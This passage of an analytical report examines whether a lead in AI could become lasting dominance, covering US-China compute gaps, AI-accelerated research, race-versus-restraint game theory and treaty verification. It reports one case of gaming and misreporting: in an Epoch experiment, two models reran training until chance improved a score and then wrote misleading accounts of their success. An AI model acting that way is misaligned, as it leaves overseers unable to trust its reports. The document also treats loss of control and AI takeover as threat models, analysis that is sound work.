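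### Which premises pluralists reject

Pluralists agree on the conclusion they want to avoid, but they attack different premises of the older argument for a single decision-maker.

| Argument | Premise it mainly rejects | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Need, because people can protect themselves | Cheap attacks that no affordable defence can stop |
| The intelligence curse | Trust, because rulers neglect people they don't need | Institutions that keep serving people with no economic power |
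| The patchwork quilt | Trust, because no one set of values suits everyone | Lasting agreement on values between very different cultures |
| AI as normal technology | Advantage, because AI spreads slowly | A lead in AI that quickly brings military or economic dominance |

None of these arguments depends mainly on denying that concentrated power would last. Drago and Laine have reason to fear that it would, since people who lose all their bargaining power may never get it back, and Leibo and colleagues don't want to find out how long a dominant patch would last. Buterin also doesn't fully reject the need for central control, because his soft pause would require international bodies that could stop AI chips worldwide.

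New evidence can therefore weaken one argument for pluralism while strengthening another. If AI research accelerated so much that one company left all the others behind, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the pace of change, and governments that had followed their advice would be badly prepared. But Drago, Laine and Leibo would have even more reason to oppose letting that company, or the government that controlled it, rule alone.

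## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

Most of the strategies described so far depend on how much a lead in AI matters. Aschenbrenner thinks it could decide who runs the world, supporters of deterrence would risk a war to prevent one, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fade. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three things as one: a lead in AI models, a resulting lead in economic or military power, and a position that rivals cannot undo. Lasting dominance requires all three. A country might have the best models without becoming much richer or stronger than its rivals, or it might become much richer and stronger but lose that position ten years later.

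### An eight-month head start

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, with one eight months behind the other. Each progresses at an ordinary pace until it reaches a certain level of capability. Its AI then speeds up the research enough to double that pace.

The leader reaches this level first and makes sixteen months of ordinary progress in the eight months before the follower gets there, which doubles its lead in capability. The follower then speeds up too, so it still reaches every later level eight months after the leader.

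Further acceleration would also make a given delay amount to more progress. If both projects sped up to ten times the ordinary rate, an eight-month delay would equal 80 months of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War, in which one side's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. For an eight-month delay to equal that lead, progress would have to run at 30 to 45 times its ordinary pace, not only in software but also in weapons and the factories that make them.

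Copying shortens the follower's delay. Suppose the follower can steal or imitate whatever the leader had three months earlier. Chip controls lengthen the delay, because a project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Suppose that with these controls, AI help speeds the follower up to only 1.5 times the ordinary pace, while the leader reaches 2 times. The table shows what happens by the time each project has advanced beyond the level where AI help begins by an amount that would take 24 months at the ordinary pace.

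| Case | Follower's delay | Leader's advantage when the follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Same path | 8 months | 16 months of ordinary progress |
| Follower copies after three months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Follower has fewer chips | 12 months | 24 months |

With fewer chips, the follower's delay keeps growing by a month for every six months of ordinary progress, even if the leader does nothing to it. A follower that is late but no slower will eventually reach the leader's present position, so to make its lead permanent, the leader has to do something irreversible before then, such as sabotaging the follower's project.

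### The American lead in late 2026

Most recent estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that the lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November.

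The American lead over China may be growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says Chinese companies had stayed three to six months behind with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November Washington and the American labs moved against all three, and Parekh expects the gap to reach nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit. Both figures are forecasts, since the restrictions are too new to have had much effect on models.

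*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This could be the same gap as one measured in months. If the best model's score rises by 6 per cent a year, a model that scores 3 per cent lower is six months behind. Comparisons of released models also leave out any better ones that companies have not released.

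All these estimates concern only models. Even nine months is only a quarter of the three-year gap that Amodei compared to Marines facing swordsmen. A stable gap in months is also poor evidence for or against lasting dominance because, in the example above, the gap would stay the same while the difference in capability grew.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) puts the American lead in compute at about nine to one, while Wang puts it at about seven to one. Parrack thinks compute is the real American advantage, worth several years, while the lead in research is worth only a few months. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. At that difference in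 speed, the Chinese lab would fall further behind over time.

Two things could cancel the American lead. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies went on competing, which would leave a single American lab with little or no advantage in compute. Parrack also calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing models or training on their outputs. American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

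### What one Chinese data centre shows

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They worked out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

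The estimate for Horinger is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

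This is good evidence that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs in one place. It is weaker evidence about the whole country, because at least two other Chinese sites are about as big and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. It also doesn't measure how well those companies use the chips they have.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict the equipment it most needs. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of that memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about a hundredth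 as much computing power as Nvidia.

The American lead in chips looks durable for several years, but part of it depends on export rules, and a president could give up years of advantage by changing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

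### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The worked example assumes that AI eventually doubles the pace of research. This already seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR, an outside evaluator, studied the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimated that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

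The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Well-specified tasks also differ from much real work in having clear answers.

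Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in research work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these matter about equally, the work must have sped up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough guess is ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff report informally. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

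That would greatly strengthen the premise of advantage, but METR's study covers only one company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. If OpenAI is getting similar help from its own models, the two companies are on the same path, and a Chinese company might follow some months later.

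Epoch has also tested whether AI can do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote misleading accounts of their success.

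Newer models that had probably read about the human method did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

This was only one task, and the two models' failure at it doesn't contradict METR, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner described needs AI that can do the entire job, and as of October 2026 Epoch had seen no sign of that. Epoch did find that models were scoring far better than they would have a year earlier.

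### Turning better models into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes AGI will be built and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Its central finding is that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to use AGI for particular tasks and do them more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

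CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over what people around the world read and hear
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from the others

The effects of AGI don't all favour the country that gets it first. Losing control of AGI would probably hurt the leader at least as much as its rival, and mass unemployment could divide the country that automated fastest. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects on American society.

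CNAS also works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The fourth phase matters most to whether a lead lasts, because it assumes that the follower can still reach AGI. CNAS expects the phases to blur if AGI turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". A government might then not know that its rival had AGI, and might even disagree with its own experts about whether it had AGI itself.

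CNAS finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim of Chinese AI as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. It also says the United States should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, which would make little sense if the first country to build AGI were sure to win.

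The amount of AI a country can run may matter as much as the quality of its best model. With nine times China's compute, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers even if both countries had equally good models. Parrack adds that if China spent half its compute on research and American developers together spent the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else. This supports the premise that the leader would gain an advantage even without an intelligence explosion, but only if those systems have enough useful work to do. Hong tested six leading models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

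China's greatest strength is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its huge expansion of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. For now this is only a partial remedy, because Chinese data centres, such as those at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, are short of good chips, not energy. Electricity would matter more if China got better chips, or if the contest moved from training models to building robots and weapons. A superintelligence could design a new interceptor quickly, but making thousands of them would still take metal, machine tools and power.

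These physical limits matter most for nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power by force, the leader would need defences against nearly every warhead, because a few that got through could destroy its cities. It would have to build and test those defences before its rivals caught up or decided to act. If the follower is eight months behind, that may be enough time for the leader to design such a system, but building it could easily take longer. Aschenbrenner's military argument therefore depends on both research and manufacturing being extremely fast.

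### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how an AGI project could come to rule the world without setting out to. If its engineers solve alignment, somebody has to decide whom the AGI should obey when its written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and whatever the AGI went on to build. After a large intelligence explosion, that might include an army, nearly the whole economy, and the means to disarm other countries without bloodshed. The project could still hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

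How likely a lead in AI is to become lasting dominance depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid progress lasts, and how far the leading project can continue without outsiders. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but doesn't know which form it would take. It also accepts that the outcome might be "not much", with competitors soon catching up and existing governments coping well.

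A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or threatening to stop supplying parts for chipmaking. An international project would be harder to restrain from outside, because it would have more military strength and might include the entire chip supply chain. MacAskill relies on broad membership to restrain the project from inside, but that membership would also weaken outsiders' ability to restrain it.

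Forethought points out that if the project became a government, giving each person a vote would let the fastest-growing country take over. After AGI, a country might multiply its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens. Forethought therefore suggests fixed shares of the vote. These would become unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to make the first arrangements temporary.

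The argument holds if the project gains an overwhelming advantage before anybody can respond, which in the eight-month example means within eight months. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and the evidence from 2026 supports only the early part of the scenario. AI is helping to build better AI, but no project is close to having the power to ignore its government.

### Outgrowing everyone else

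A country might also become dominant without threatening anybody. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the route is economic. Today, rich economies grow at a roughly steady rate, so one that is twice the size of another stays twice the size. After AGI, a country could invest its output in making more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. Forethought uses the equation

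Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one country starts at 2 and growing by 2 per cent a year, and another at 1 and growing by 1 per cent. After 25 years the first is three times as big, after 40 years six times, and after 49 years about 51 times. Yet the smaller country is always exactly 50 years behind on the same curve. This is the eight-month example on a larger scale, and it shows how a fixed delay can produce almost any difference in size. After 50 years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real economy's growth.

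Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. It then considers several objections from people who accept that it might.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger than America's and would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share that far, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

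No country makes everything it needs. If America suddenly stopped trading, its output might fall to a third of its current level, and so might everyone else's. But if every country's output fell by the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output would keep that share. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

The objection to lasting dominance that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to think, which made similar systems much easier for others to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. An American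 AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban a great many profitable sales.

Members of a coalition might refuse to leave others behind because that would set a precedent for doing the same to some of them. If 51 people out of 100 can form a trading group and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

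Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends current chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. That is close to Amodei's strategy, but the outcome would be more lopsided than the one he describes. A small group that had seized control of the American government could also make the effort.

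Copying might become harder after AI takes over research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that there would then be no human researchers to bribe, hire away or plant as spies, and argues that AIs would be easier to stop from leaking secrets than a whole industry of people. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Until AI passes Epoch's test of doing a research project without people checking its work, there will still be people who know the secrets, and some of them will change jobs.

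A country could also gain lasting dominance by taking control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so that country's economy could become far larger than any limited to the earth. Forethought thinks this would mostly let an already dominant country stay dominant. It could create dominance only if a modest lead on earth were enough to claim nearly everything in space.

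Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention. Nuclear weapons can protect a country's territory, but they don't stop its share of the world economy from shrinking. To prevent that, its government would have to threaten war over another country's growth, which might be hard to justify until the gap between the two economies was already very large.

### Dominance without a threshold

Much of the writing about AGI assumes that a country becomes dominant when its AI crosses some line. Mazarr's expectation of gradual, uneven progress is a reason to doubt this. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, gives a reason to think that a country could still become dominant through gradual progress.

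Sytsma models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how many chips and other capital they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI, and profits that pay for more chips. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader and invests. Small differences in the strength of these effects can determine whether the gap shrinks or grows. In a crude version of this idea, if feedback adds 30 per cent to the gap each year and copying removes 40 per cent, a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 6 after five years. If the two rates are reversed, it grows to about 16 and keeps growing.

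Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and the results fell into two groups: in one, copying and the cost of expansion eroded the lead, and in the other, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but wasn't necessary, because wide use and reinvestment could produce it more slowly. The absence of a threshold is therefore a good argument against a single winning moment, but it does little to rule out lasting dominance.

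In the simulations, the follower could often delay or avoid the slower kind of dominance by acting while the gap was small, but an intelligence explosion was hard to stop once it had begun. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that companies can deploy it reliably, with no misuse or loss of control. Hong found that current AI models can't yet do an Epoch employee's job, so the simulations describe a later stage than 2026.

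Some of the forces in the model are already at work. The acceleration at Anthropic and the American advantage in chips tend to widen the gap, while distillation, smuggling and cheap Chinese models that anyone can download tend to narrow it. For now, the lead in AI models is still less than a year. The available measurements don't show which forces will be stronger once AI can do research without people.

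## Whether rivals would race or agree

If a lead in AI could grow into lasting dominance, governments have a reason to compete for it. Aschenbrenner and many American politicians add that China will race whatever the United States does, so Americans can only choose between winning and losing. This claim could be wrong even if a lead would be decisive, because China's choice also depends on what each government fears and how well it can watch the other.

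### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions, which underlie the case for racing, should expect a race to defeat its own purpose.

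The leader's advantage would be decisive only if its capabilities jumped too quickly for anyone to keep pace and its AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. A rival that expected this might attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape the risk of a Chinese attack, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres, their power supply and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because stopping Chinese spies from stealing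 the results would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers, and that such rapid progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. Even if people kept control, the few in command of the AI would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had gained over China.

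This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who shares its assumptions and expects a great temptation to strike first. It is weaker against someone who thinks dominance could come slowly, as in Sytsma's simulations, because a country could then compete for years without alarming its rivals into war. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a slow advantage would become decisive, since rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread.

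Even if racing is dangerous, holding back may not be safe. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If those leaders think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build their own. They would change their minds only if they became more confident that China would hold back too.

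### The race as a game

A simple game shows how much depends on that confidence. Two governments each decide whether to race or restrain themselves. The payoffs are illustrative. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. But any race has a chance c of ending in loss of control, which gives both governments −10.

Suppose the other side holds back. A government that races can then expect

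5(1 − c) − 10c = 5 − 15c

If c is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent, this is more than the 3 it would get from restraint. If the other side races, racing gives 2 − 12c on average and restraint gives −10c, because a country that holds back still suffers if its rival loses control. Racing is then better unless disaster is certain.

| Chance of losing control (c) | Other side restrains: restrain / race | Other side races: restrain / race | Confidence in the other side's restraint needed |
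|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 / 4.25 | −0.5 / 1.4 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 3 / 3.5 | −1 / 0.8 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 3 / 2 | −2 / −0.4 | About 62% |
| 30% | 3 / 0.5 | −3 / −1.6 | About 36% |
| 50% | 3 / −2.5 | −5 / −4 | About 15% |

Below 13 per cent, each government gains by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. People who call a race unavoidable usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind. Above 13 per cent, each government would rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

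The last column shows how likely the other side must be to hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. This probability falls quickly as the danger grows, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that governments don't need perfect verification. If both sides thought a race had a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, even a doubtful promise of restraint might be enough.

The dispute is therefore partly about c and partly about trust, but it is also about the payoffs. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 35 per cent. If losing control counted as −100, because it might mean human extinction, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. If a race had an 8 per cent chance of loss of control and a separate 8 per cent chance of causing a ruinous war, the combined risk would be about 15 per cent, above the original 13 per cent threshold.

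The less worried government has the most influence on the outcome. If American leaders put c at 5 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 30, the Americans will race regardless, and the Chinese, knowing this, will race too. So persuading only one side that superintelligence is dangerous isn't enough.

The game also assumes that two racers are no more likely to lose control than one, which may understate the danger of racing. If a single racer had a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but competition raised it to 40, a side whose rival was racing would get −2 by holding back and −2.8 by joining the race. Restraint would then be best whatever the other side did. A government that believed this would have reason to stop alone, even though it expected to lose the race.

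### Leaders and followers

The United States and China aren't equally placed, which affects what each would do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower. Each can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe, which lowers its chance of winning. The main unknown is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

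When two equal rivals compete for a winner-take-all prize and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, they face a trust dilemma.

Suppose the leader is so far ahead that it would win about 95 per cent of the time if both sides acted alike. It can reasonably pause even if the follower doesn't. But racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from about 5 to 18 per cent, so the follower races unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A large lead therefore makes Amodei's plan to slow down while staying ahead safer for the leader, but it may give the follower less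 reason to be careful.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that there is only limited room for a moratorium today, but that it is growing as people take loss of control more seriously. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite government action, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Public concern may well be rising, but the revocation shows how easily a government can change course. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

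### Is China racing?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a commercial interest in the story. But if American leaders act on it, China may feel forced to race. Dung also helped write Roussel's paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the three works are not independent.

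Official Chinese writing treats AI as urgent, but a government can want AI quickly throughout its economy without trying to build superintelligence first. Two articles in Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, argue for speed. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy, notes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI") that Xi Jinping has twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and regards its faster development as a strategic question. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, place China in the first tier of AI development and in a critical window.

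ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives more direct evidence of interest in AGI. China's Five-Year Plan now treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models, and a growing number of Chinese scientists think self-improving AI is a promising way to reach AGI. But most of them don't picture a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software. If China's leaders share that view, they have less reason than Aschenbrenner supposes to stake everything on a race, and less reason to attack an American project. They could change their minds quickly if American progress kept accelerating.

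Some prominent Chinese scientists favour caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline advises "better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for putting safety first. State media usually print only what the leadership finds acceptable, but Zeng's view isn't government policy. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

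This suggests that China is trying hard to catch up in AI, but not that it has begun an all-out project to reach superintelligence first. Its official calls for caution are harder to interpret, because a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for restraint whether or not it feared losing control of AI. Letting foreigners inspect its data centres would be better evidence of that fear, but neither China nor the United States has done so.

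### Talks and promises in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China held talks and made promises about AI, but they didn't announce any verified limits. Governments can use talks to explain their concerns and promises to state their intentions, but a verified limit goes further because each side can check that the other is keeping to it.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had discussed AI with China in Geneva in 2024. Xi then visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reported that on 26 September both governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super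 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker result, in which the two sides would only continue their dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments". The governments' joint announcement is better evidence of what they promised, but Greer's remark suggests they had settled few of the details.

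A working channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face hit Chinese computers, officials in Beijing would want to know at once whether the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation if they believed it. But the channel would not slow the development of more capable agents.

On 29 September Trump and six American companies reached a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, and that the administration was considering giving the commitments legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums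 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could pass every audit and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The accord also gives China little reassurance, since it doesn't commit the United States to any limit that Chinese officials could check.

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

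Trump and Xi's most specific promise, as reported by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new promise will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer has thought about an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

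Trump and Xi still disagreed about international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might control or hold back AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi also asked for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China often says that the United Nations should have a central role so that developing countries have an equal voice. Xiao's *Beyond the AI race* repeats that position and argues that the leading AI countries should cooperate instead of competing.

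On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Earlier that month, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, but neither the United States nor China joined.

### What inspectors could check

Verification is difficult partly because inspectors may learn too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state must reveal enough to prove it is complying without endangering its own security. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival examine the AI in its air defences, even if it had nothing to hide about superintelligence.

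This problem is smallest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and few other activities depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would come much closer to meeting them, because it would need unusually large data centres and no economy would yet rely on its product. They suggest keeping the chips that train the largest models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one site without seeing the other.

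That distinction was easier to make in 2024 than it is now. The companies nearest to superintelligence sell their most advanced models to millions of customers and use the same models to speed up their own research. Inspectors may therefore have no separate superintelligence project to find, and would have to judge what a commercial data centre was doing, which requires much more access than counting data centres.

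| What a treaty might limit | How others could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, physical counts | Smuggling and chips that owners never declared |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use and visits | Developers who spread their work over many sites |
| Large training runs | Inspectors, or chips that record how their owners use them | A forbidden run disguised as permitted work |
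| Better algorithms | Audits, interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas, which leave hardly any physical trace |
| Small or hidden projects | Spies and whistleblowers | Work that needs no unusual building or power supply |

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's site at Horinger shows roughly what outsiders can learn about a data centre without permission. Epoch could locate the site, but its highest estimate of the site's capacity was nearly four times its lowest. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

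Even imperfect inspection could make restraint the better choice, including for governments that don't much fear losing control. Suppose inspectors might catch a government cheating early enough for its rival to join the race with no lasting disadvantage. If caught, the cheating government would get the result of a mutual race instead of the prize for racing alone. The chance of early detection needed to make restraint the better choice would be 67 per cent if c were zero, 44 per cent if c were 5 per cent and only 19 per cent if c were 10 per cent.

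This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a few months of secret work could bring overwhelming superiority. It works only if others can detect the cheating and respond before the cheater gains that superiority. If the cheater kept part of its head start, inspectors would have to be more reliable, and if superintelligence took only weeks to build, no realistic system would be fast enough.

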